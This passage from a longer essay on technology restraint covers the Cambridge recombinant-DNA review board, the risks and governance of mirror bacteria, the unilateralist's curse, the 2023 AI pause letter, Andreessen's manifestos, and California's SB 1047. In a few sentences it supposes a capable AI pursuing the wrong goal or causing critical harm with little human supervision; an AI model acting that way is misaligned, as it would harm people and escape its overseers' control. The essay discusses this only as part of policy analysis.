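He explained his choice in a memo to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He didn't want supporters and opponents on the board, because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The dispute was among scientists, so it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and hadn't taken a side, and he saw a problem in letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He instead appointed eight residents, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun who worked with a local hospital, and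 a public health nurse. Two were doctors, one a specialist in infectious diseases, but none had done research in biology.

The members met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. They decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use the weakened bacteria. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this was stricter than necessary. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson was still impressed with the board, as was George Wald, a colleague who opposed the research.

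In February 1977 the council passed the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted for them after his proposal for a total ban failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among workers. A violation could bring a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The NIH guidelines then bound only scientists with federal funding, as The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) noted, but the ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, including any a company might open.

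Although the process took seven months and produced rules very close to the experts' own, the residents could have said no, which gave the decision more democratic legitimacy than it would have had coming from molecular biologists. The board's vote is also evidence against the idea that ordinary people will ban whatever frightens them. Many people in Cambridge were frightened, and a group of them voted to let the research continue after studying the evidence for four months.

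A city is too small to decide the matter alone, however. A microbe that escaped from Harvard could have spread beyond the city, and a determined scientist could have done the research elsewhere. In *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Dalton quoted Barbara Ackerman, a councillor who supported the research, as saying that if scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

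### Why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would reverse all of them. Its molecules would fit one another, so it would work like an ordinary cell, but they would fit poorly with the molecules of other life. People would have to build such an organism, because existing life evolves in small steps and can't reverse all its molecules at once.

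*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, 2024) warned that a mirror bacterium might be able to infect humans, other animals and plants. Bacteria regularly get into our bodies through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. To recognise a new germ properly, immune cells have to cut up its proteins and show the fragments to other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked, even if they grew slowly. A single bacterium that divided once a day would have about a trillion descendants after 40 days, if they had enough food and nothing killed them.

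Mirror bacteria could probably find food, because some nutrients have no handedness and *E. coli* can grow on these alone. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the ability to digest ordinary glucose. In soil or water, it would be safe from the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not harm it either. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would spread like an invasive species and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could use them to treat every forest and ocean.

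Scientists could try to make the bacterium safe by designing it to need a chemical that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because the bacterium might evolve its way out of the dependence, and once it existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They want to ban any research that aims to create a mirror organism, and also to ban making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

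They want other work on mirror molecules to continue. The body can't easily break these molecules down, so they can be used in long-lasting drugs. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Chemists can make such molecules without a living mirror cell, so medicine would lose very little if nobody created one.

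### Who gave the warning, and who doubts it

The Science article had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were warning about. Most of the group had been sceptical of the danger at first. Several were giving up an ambition of their own, so it is difficult to dismiss them as outsiders who dislike technology.

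The campaign does have links with effective altruism. James Smith, one of the 38, directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works on preventing mirror life. He gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement. Few people are shaping mirror-life policy, and listeners heard that they could probably become their country's expert on it within a few weeks or months.

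Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the scientists had to extrapolate from ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. British science advisers have pointed out that the reversed structure might help the bacterium evade the immune system but might also make infection harder, according to a Russian-language article on kz24.news, *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). Many germs infect us with molecules that evolved to grip our cells, and mirror versions wouldn't fit. Adamala and colleagues reply that a germ the immune system can't fight might not need such molecules. A mirror bacterium might also lose out to ordinary bacteria that can eat more kinds of food.

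These doubts matter less than they would for AI, because a ban on mirror life postpones few benefits. If creating a mirror bacterium has a one in a thousand chance of killing a billion people, the expected loss is a million lives, and a scientific achievement with no clear medical use can't make up for that. For AI, the same risk would have to be weighed against the lives that better medicine might save.

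Most of the dispute is about how early in the research to set the limit. A ban on the finished bacterium would come very late if laboratories had already made all its parts, but many of those parts have other uses. Scientists who helped host a meeting on mirror life in Singapore in September 2026 wrote in The Straits Times that there is no consensus on where to set the limit, and suggested that scrutiny should increase as research gets closer to a living cell.

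### What governments and funders had decided by late 2026

In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum on how to govern the research. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium, but neither body can bind a government.

The United States Government (2026) adopted the firmest measure in July, when it put the creation of mirror organisms on a list of life-sciences research that federal agencies may not fund. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Many effective altruists would welcome this restriction, although the administration that adopted it campaigns against them. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy can't stop a laboratory that takes no federal money. Congress would have to pass a law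 to extend it to everyone.

That gap is serious if one successful laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, make this point in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, and recommend monitoring and verification alongside voluntary restraint.

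How soon mirror life could be created is uncertain. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Smith's interview put the remaining cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It wasn't a mirror cell, but similar methods might one day produce one. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a sufficiently powerful AI could make mirror life possible much sooner.

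### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that creating a mirror bacterium would be a disaster, that 20 groups could do it, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it's safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, even though every group is careful and means well. With 5 groups it would be about 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%.

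Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, called this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. If the groups' estimates form a bell curve around the truth, the highest of 20 will on average be almost two standard deviations too high.

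Requiring several groups to agree makes a wrong decision to go ahead less likely. If a project needed the support of three of the 20 groups, the chance would fall from 64% to about 8%. If it needed a majority, 11 groups would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would be less than one in a billion. Real groups read the same papers and share many of the same errors, so a vote would help much less than these figures suggest. Even so, a group that is alone in wanting to proceed should ask what the others have noticed. Berg did roughly this in 1971, when he asked his colleagues about the SV40 experiment before continuing.

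The unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking a technology. If any one of 20 regulators could block a useful technology, and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them blocked it. Many accelerationists think this happened to nuclear power. The argument therefore supports collective decisions, and it supports caution only when going ahead would be harder to undo than waiting. A utility can close a bad reactor, and a government can lift a mistaken ban on mirror bacteria, but nobody could remove mirror bacteria that had spread through the soil.

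Collective judgement can also include people who aren't scientists. A vote among the 20 laboratories able to build a mirror bacterium would correct the mistakes of the most optimistic laboratory, but it would exclude billions of people who would bear the consequences.

### Whether early restraint needs less force

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling technology. A technology is easy to control early on, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to say what they should control. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

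The Cambridge moratorium was easy to accept partly because it came early. Harvard's new laboratory wasn't due to open until May or June 1977, so a halt that ended in February barely affected the university, though it did delay MIT, which had some P3 laboratories ready. Closing Germany's reactors was much more disruptive because the country already depended on them. Today, a ban on mirror life would be easier than either, since there is no mirror organism to destroy and no industry to compensate. If building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, funders can prevent it by refusing to pay, without anyone having to monitor people in their homes.

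Enforcement would become more intrusive if small laboratories could one day build a mirror bacterium with ordinary supplies. Adamala and colleagues suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of mirror DNA components, which would be a small intrusion while few people buy them. Someone who fears a surveillance state but thinks the danger is real therefore has a reason to support narrow limits now.

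Early restraint is also more likely to be a mistake, because it rests on less evidence. The fears of 1974 turned out to be exaggerated, but the restrictions did limited damage because scientists could test whether the fears were justified and the NIH could relax its rules. Scientists can't safely test a whole mirror bacterium that way. They can still study how immune systems react to mirror molecules, and Adamala and colleagues say they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life wasn't so dangerous. A law against mirror life could require legislators to review such evidence every few years and vote on whether to renew the ban.

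Early restraint is easy because hardly anyone has a stake in the technology yet, but that also tends to make it less democratic. Cambridge residents filled City Hall only after Harvard planned a laboratory in their city. Mirror life has no such laboratory to draw public attention, so a few dozen specialists could settle the policy before most people had heard of it.

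## The 2023 letter for a six-month AI pause and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Hardly anyone had a stake in mirror life when scientists proposed banning it, but by 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were competing to release AI and millions of people had tried ChatGPT. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced AI systems. Marc Andreessen attacked people who wanted to slow AI in two widely read texts, published in June and October. Politicians and journalists now joined an argument between restraint and acceleration that had mostly taken place on forums and social media.

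### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Until shortly before the letter, many of the people most worried about AI had not tried to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that the AI safety community, which overlaps heavily with effective altruism, had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. She leaned towards slowing some research, but mainly argued that slowing AI deserved serious thought.

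Grace thinks people wrongly assume that slowing a technology would be a radical step. She lists technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, recombinant DNA, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, and as far as she knows, they never explicitly agreed not to. She also points out that valuable inventions are often delayed for much more mundane reasons. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

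Her list also shows how much harm restraint can do. It includes a ban by American regulators on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, and at that rate about 15 million people died of strep A during it. No vaccine had been approved by 2023, so an earlier start might have saved only a small share of them, but even a tenth would be 1.5 million people. Grace accepts that much of the caution on her list was probably excessive. She uses the list to show that people can slow a technology, but an accelerationist could use it to argue that they do so far too readily.

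She also argues that regulators don't have to understand AI to slow it down, because badly written rules slow things down all the time. Accelerationists would agree that such rules slow things down, and would take that as a reason to keep regulators away.

### Whether AI developers are in an arms race

People usually dismissed a slowdown on the grounds that someone less careful would build powerful AI first. Grace tested this argument with a simple game. Two players have ten units each, and each decides whether to use one unit to build a powerful AI. If only one player builds, she takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything.

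If her rival holds back, a player who builds loses one unit on average, so she should hold back too. If her rival builds, holding back loses ten units whatever happens, while building loses six on average, so she should build. Other levels of danger give different answers:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
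| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. At those odds the game is an ordinary arms race, but its payoffs make extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the risk above which a player should hold back if her rival does falls from 45% to about 8%. The risk above which she should hold back even if her rival builds stays at 90%, because holding back can't remove the danger in that case. A player who puts the risk at 10% should then hold back only if she expects her rival to do the same, so an agreement that both sides can check would be worth much more than one side's promise to stop.

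Grace also built a model in which one developer's safety research makes the other's system safer. With some plausible numbers, a developer should go as slowly as possible even though its rival is racing and uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Grace says these models are flawed and that small changes can reverse the answer, but they are still a good reason to doubt that racing is obviously right.

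### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they didn't agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. Other AI research could continue, and people could keep using systems already released.

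The letter called for rules to ensure that AI systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and for developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive. This is a strong precautionary principle applied to one kind of AI, and it is stricter than the effective altruists' basic argument can justify.

The demand was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the amount of computation used in training, which regulators could at least measure. The institute also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm and tracking of large computing facilities, but it conceded that all this would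 take longer than six months, so the pause could only have started that work.

Enforcing such a pause in 2023 would have taken much less power than Bostrom's panopticon, because only a handful of companies could train a system beyond GPT-4. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, pointed out in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that very few companies make the necessary chips and that the computing centres are visible from space. But he expected developers to find ways of building equally capable AI with far less hardware, and compared this to nuclear bombs shrinking until they fit in a suitcase. If he is right, a limit that lasted for decades would become steadily harder to enforce without watching ordinary people.

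### How far it was an effective altruist project

Effective altruists helped fund the institute, but so did people with other views. The EA Forum's page *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with the movement. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research grants, and his foundation was a major donor. The institute says that Vitalik Buterin is its largest donor by far and has no influence on its positions. Buterin later proposed d/acc, and EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that in March 2026 he publicly explained where he and the institute agree and differ.

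The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives signed in the first few days. Some early signatures were fake. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures, though other reports from 2023 put the number above 50,000.

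Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. He wrote in Time that six months was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers whose work the letter cited objected for the opposite reason. In a statement from DAIR (2023), the institute Gebru founded, they accused the letter of fearmongering about imaginary digital minds and blamed longtermism for distracting people from harm that AI companies were already causing. They also made their own version of the elitism charge, agreeing with the letter that unelected technology executives must not make decisions about AI but objecting to well-funded academics making them either. They wanted a say for people such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and migrants subject to automated border controls. These critics want more regulation, so someone can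 think the fear of extinction is exaggerated without wanting AI to develop faster.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 responses, and interviewed 21 people, whose professions included computer science, law, and business.

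Almost none of the signatories who explained their reasons had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. People signed to get the attention of the public and regulators, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies a way to slow down without looking weak.

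A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about false information, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Several objected to the way companies released AI. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

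The paper was coursework for an MIT class and was not peer-reviewed. About three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not respond, and those who did may have described their own motives too favorably. But the respondents had little reason to play down their agreement with a letter they had signed. The study suggests Andreessen's picture of frightened believers fits only some of the letter's supporters. It also means the long list of signatures is weak evidence for the danger of extinction, since many of the experts on it signed for other reasons.

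Such alliances can make it unclear what everyone believes. One reader, reviewing Grace's essay *Let's think* on the Alignment Forum, ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 but feared that working with people who care little about extinction would make it harder to think clearly about the subject.

### What happened to the demand

No company paused. Tegmark said in MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) that the companies were still developing AI at full speed and that America had no meaningful regulation. He also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without being called scaremongers.

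By that standard the letter did well. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, lists what governments did in the following year. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have forced politicians to think about AI anyway. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which shows how easily voters can undo this kind of restraint by electing someone else.

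A pause might have changed less than either side assumed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company wasn't training GPT-5 yet. But Google was training its Gemini model by May and would have had to stop if Gemini was going to pass the letter's limit.

In the two years after the letter, developers built systems far more capable than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, which counts against the letter's timing. It is weaker evidence against the general danger, because the concern was always about systems more capable than developers could build at the time.

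### Baptists and bootleggers

In his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen used an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to explain the demand for AI regulation. Some American states used to ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition from shops. Yandle suggested that regulations often last when they have both kinds of supporter.

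Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would earn more if regulation kept out new competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers know what they want, so the final rules protect large companies and do little for the public.

Licensing can favour large companies over start-ups, which is a good reason to examine a proposed rule closely. Suppose that complying with a licensing law costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend only 0.05% of it on compliance, but a start-up with a budget of $10 million would spend half. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he would support licences for the most powerful AI, and Andreessen was right to ask whom they would help.

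The letter fits his theory less well. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI, the leader, and helped companies that were behind. Spinellis made this complaint in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, noting that many signatories worked for such companies. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which is plausible for most of these companies. The bootleggers are different for each rule, so critics have to work out who would gain from each one.

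Even when the bootlegger theory is right about who profits from a restriction, it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Drug gangs profit from the ban on selling fentanyl, and fentanyl is still dangerous. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and would lose money if strict rules slowed them down. He suggests that anyone paid to raise alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger, and by that test an investor who profits from AI's growth is one too.

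### Deaths, markets and experts

Andreessen answers the claim that AI could kill everyone by saying that AI isn't alive, so it no more wants to kill us than a toaster does. But people who worry about AI expect danger from a capable system that pursues the wrong goal, and a system doesn't have to be alive to do that. A chess program has no wishes in the human sense, but it still makes the moves that beat you. Andreessen's stronger objection is to ask what observation would prove the worriers wrong. Both he and they should be able to say what would change their minds.

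In the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, published that October, Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that stopping an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". A long general delay could easily cost lives, since people would die waiting for the benefits. But a halt to the largest training runs would still allow narrower systems, which Grace thinks could do a lot for medicine and perhaps for ageing. And if people who delay a cure are responsible for everyone who dies waiting, then people who rush a dangerous technology are responsible for everyone it kills. Andreessen can avoid that conclusion only by denying the danger, so his moral argument adds nothing to his disagreement with effective altruists about the facts.

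The Techno-Optimist Manifesto takes its argument about markets from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. Information about what people need and what things cost to make is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. No central planner can collect it all, but prices respond to it, so a decentralised economy makes better use of knowledge than a planned one. This is a strong reason not to let a committee decide which AI products people should have. The argument works less well for catastrophes, because prices reflect only the losses that somebody expects to pay for. Nobody could collect on an insurance policy against human extinction, so developers don't face premiums that rise with the risk they take. Decentralisation also lets the most optimistic developer decide for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

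Andreessen's last complaint is about experts who make decisions for other people and never suffer if they are wrong. Regulators often do face lopsided incentives. An official who approves a dangerous drug may lose her job, but one who delays a good drug will probably never hear from the families of people who died waiting. This could easily be why the ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted so long. But an investor in AI doesn't bear the full consequences of his mistakes either. He can lose only the money he put in, while his share of the gains has no limit. The useful reform would make both groups answer for their decisions, for example by making developers liable for harm and requiring regulators to publish estimates of the deaths caused by their delays.

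### The proactionary principle

Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an enemy, but a more careful alternative to it had existed for almost twenty years. In 2004 the philosopher Max More, who led a group of technological optimists called the Extropy Institute, proposed the proactionary principle, which starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under this principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology must justify the restriction with science rather than popular fears, count the benefits people would lose, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

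Much of this is compatible with effective altruism. The basic argument for restraint also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction and weighs the losses from delay against the danger. An effective altruist could use More's principle to support a ban on mirror bacteria, since they are very dangerous and a ban would sacrifice almost nothing.

They would disagree about dangers that nobody has seen yet. More's principle puts known and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, which is sensible when an invention can fail on a small scale first. But extinction is hypothetical until it happens. Regulators who took this rule literally would address a proven danger that kills a thousand people a year before an unproven one with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A longtermist could reject this rule and accept the rest of the principle.

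The manifesto is cruder than its precursor, Max More's Proactionary Principle. More requires an estimate of the harm from restricting a technology as well as the harm from allowing it, and he accepts restrictions when a danger is both likely enough and severe enough. When Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, he leaves out the harm that slowing down might prevent.

### Fear, profit and hope

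Accelerationists call people who want to slow AI fearful, and those people call accelerationists greedy. Neither accusation can refute an argument whose steps others can check.

Motives matter more when an argument depends on somebody's judgement. Nobody can derive the chance of an AI catastrophe from a formula, so people rely partly on what informed researchers think. Fear could raise those researchers' estimates, just as money could lower an investor's. Grace noticed that hope, a less obvious source of bias, affected some of her own acquaintances. They believed that AI could give people long and wonderful lives, and found it hard to accept a delay that might mean dying just before then.

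Researchers could test for these biases. If fear inflates estimates, they should rise when people watch a frightening film that contains no new information, and fall when people have to spell out each step by which the disaster would happen. Easily frightened people's estimates should also prove less accurate on questions whose answers are now known. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that the latest prediction for artificial general intelligence was 2026. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus still didn't expect even a weak form of it until August 2028. The earlier prediction was too early, an error that either fear or hope might explain, and one forecast is far too little to judge anybody by.

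If profit is the motive, the evidence should look different. Researchers who join an AI company might lower their estimates of the danger after receiving shares, even if they have learned nothing new. A company might describe its technology as dangerous when it wants licences and as harmless when it faces liability.

To judge whether hope is biasing someone's view of AI, it helps to separate how likely a disaster is from how much risk is worth taking. An old person may reasonably accept more risk than a young one, but her age doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. If older people with the same information also give lower estimates of the danger, hope is probably distorting their judgement.

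People in effective altruism have defended nuclear power and volunteered to be infected in a vaccine trial, which is some evidence that a general fear of technology doesn't drive the movement. They could still be too frightened of AI in particular. Statements that go against a person's interests deserve extra weight. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and warned about the technology he had spent his career developing. Greed is therefore an unlikely explanation for his view, though that doesn't show he was right.

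### Effective altruists debate a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held *AI Pause Debate Week*, where invited writers argued about whether people should campaign for a pause. The debate shows that effective altruists had no agreed position six months after the letter. It can't show how many of them held each view, because the guests were there to disagree and some did not consider themselves effective altruists.

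Supporters of a pause wanted more time for alignment research and for governments to write rules. David Manheim thought a short halt would achieve little by itself and wanted an international system that could stop unsafe AI. Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, argued for taking the case to the public. A commenter on *Debate series: should we push for a pause on the development of AI?* added that asking for a pause shows people you are serious, since it is hard to tell the public that a technology might kill them without asking anyone to stop building it.

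Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire. She thought it would make alignment research worse, because researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 and weaker systems, while the dangerous behaviour might appear only in stronger ones. Her objection is serious against a long pause at the wrong time, but weaker against six months in 2023, when researchers still understood very little about how GPT-4 worked and could have spent the time studying it. Her argument also supports saving a pause until systems are closer to dangerous, much as Bostrom later recommended.

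She also worried about stockpiled computing power. If chip makers keep working during a pause, developers can make a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs would normally quadruple every year. The first run after a six-month pause could then be twice as large as the last one before it, and the first after a two-year pause could be 16 times as large, with no smaller systems in between to reveal problems. The jump would be smaller if the pause also made companies buy fewer chips, and a limit that rose gradually would avoid most of it.

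Her third objection was that research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. For example, a careful developer might be a year ahead of a careless one, with a 5% chance of catastrophe if the careful one reaches superintelligence first and a 20% chance otherwise. A six-month pause that only the careful developer obeyed would halve its lead. An 18-month pause would put the careless developer ahead and raise the risk to 20%. To prevent this, the letter called for all the key developers to join the pause, but it could not compel them to.

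Other writers feared that a pause would never end. A government might set up a licensing system for an emergency and then keep it because officials never felt certain enough to remove it, as was often the case with American nuclear regulators. Grace found the fear that AI research would never restart so wild that she thought she was missing too much of the reasoning to answer it. A law that expired unless legislators voted to renew it would make a permanent pause less likely, but Yudkowsky had asked for a moratorium with no end date.

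## California's SB 1047 and the laws and campaigns that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the biggest AI developers take precautions against catastrophes. It was a much smaller demand than the pause letter's, and Wiener needed the votes of elected legislators to pass it. The bill is therefore a good test of the charge that a small group of effective altruists wants to decide for everyone. The governor vetoed it, but weaker laws followed, and in 2026 supporters and opponents of such laws spent more than $110 million on elections to Congress.

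### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to an AI model only if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computer operations and cost more than $100 million. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that many operations. The bill also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data).

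SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale by an AI acting with little human supervision could also count. Harm didn't count if the AI had only given someone information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

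The bill was far less restrictive than a pause. A developer could train a model of any size without asking permission, and didn't have to submit its first compliance statement until 30 days after release. The bill prohibited using or releasing a model only if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would judge whether there was such a risk, and the state could sue if it disagreed.

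Enforcing the bill would have required little coercion. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation hurt someone, involved property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop. The most intrusive rule would have required companies that rent out computing power to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of customers who bought enough to train a covered model, which very few could afford.

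### Sponsors, opponents and votes

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The first links the bill to effective altruism, since it is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The other two have different origins. Encode Justice is a youth-led group, and Economic Security California Action is best known for work on guaranteed income. Its director, Teri Olle, argued in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener that the bill would let the public decide how AI benefits society.

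The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm a16z, the California Chamber of Commerce, and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The large developers would have had to follow the bill's rules. Most of the start-ups a16z invests in would not, but many of them build on models that larger companies publish. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it wasn't certain.

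The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 in May 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, FastDemocracy's record of the bill, lists 48 of the Assembly's 80 members voting for it that August. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill received.

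### What each side got wrong

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, complained to KQED that the bill would force start-ups to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". He was wrong about nearly all start-ups. The bill would have imposed no developer duties on a start-up that spent $5 million fine-tuning somebody else's model, and a company that can spend $100 million training a model isn't small.

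Some opponents also warned that developers could go to prison. An earlier draft required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the final text had only civil penalties. Others thought the shutdown rule would end open AI models, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. But the rule covered only models the developer still controlled.

The worry behind that claim was more reasonable. Before publishing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it would cause critical harm, and people can often remove a model's safeguards once they have a copy. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models, which would have hurt start-ups that rely on them, even though the bill never mentioned start-ups. That would be a serious loss if the models are harmless, but the bill was meant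 to stop companies from publishing a model that could help someone make a virus.

Supporters also exaggerated, though less. Four technology policy thinkers quoted by KQED called the bill "remarkably light-touch", which was fair in comparison with a pause. But "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" are vague, and courts had hardly applied them to AI, so a developer couldn't know in advance what would satisfy a judge. Supporters also often pointed out that the bill prohibited the use of AI only in extreme cases, but the safety plan and yearly audit applied to every covered model, including those that turned out to be harmless.

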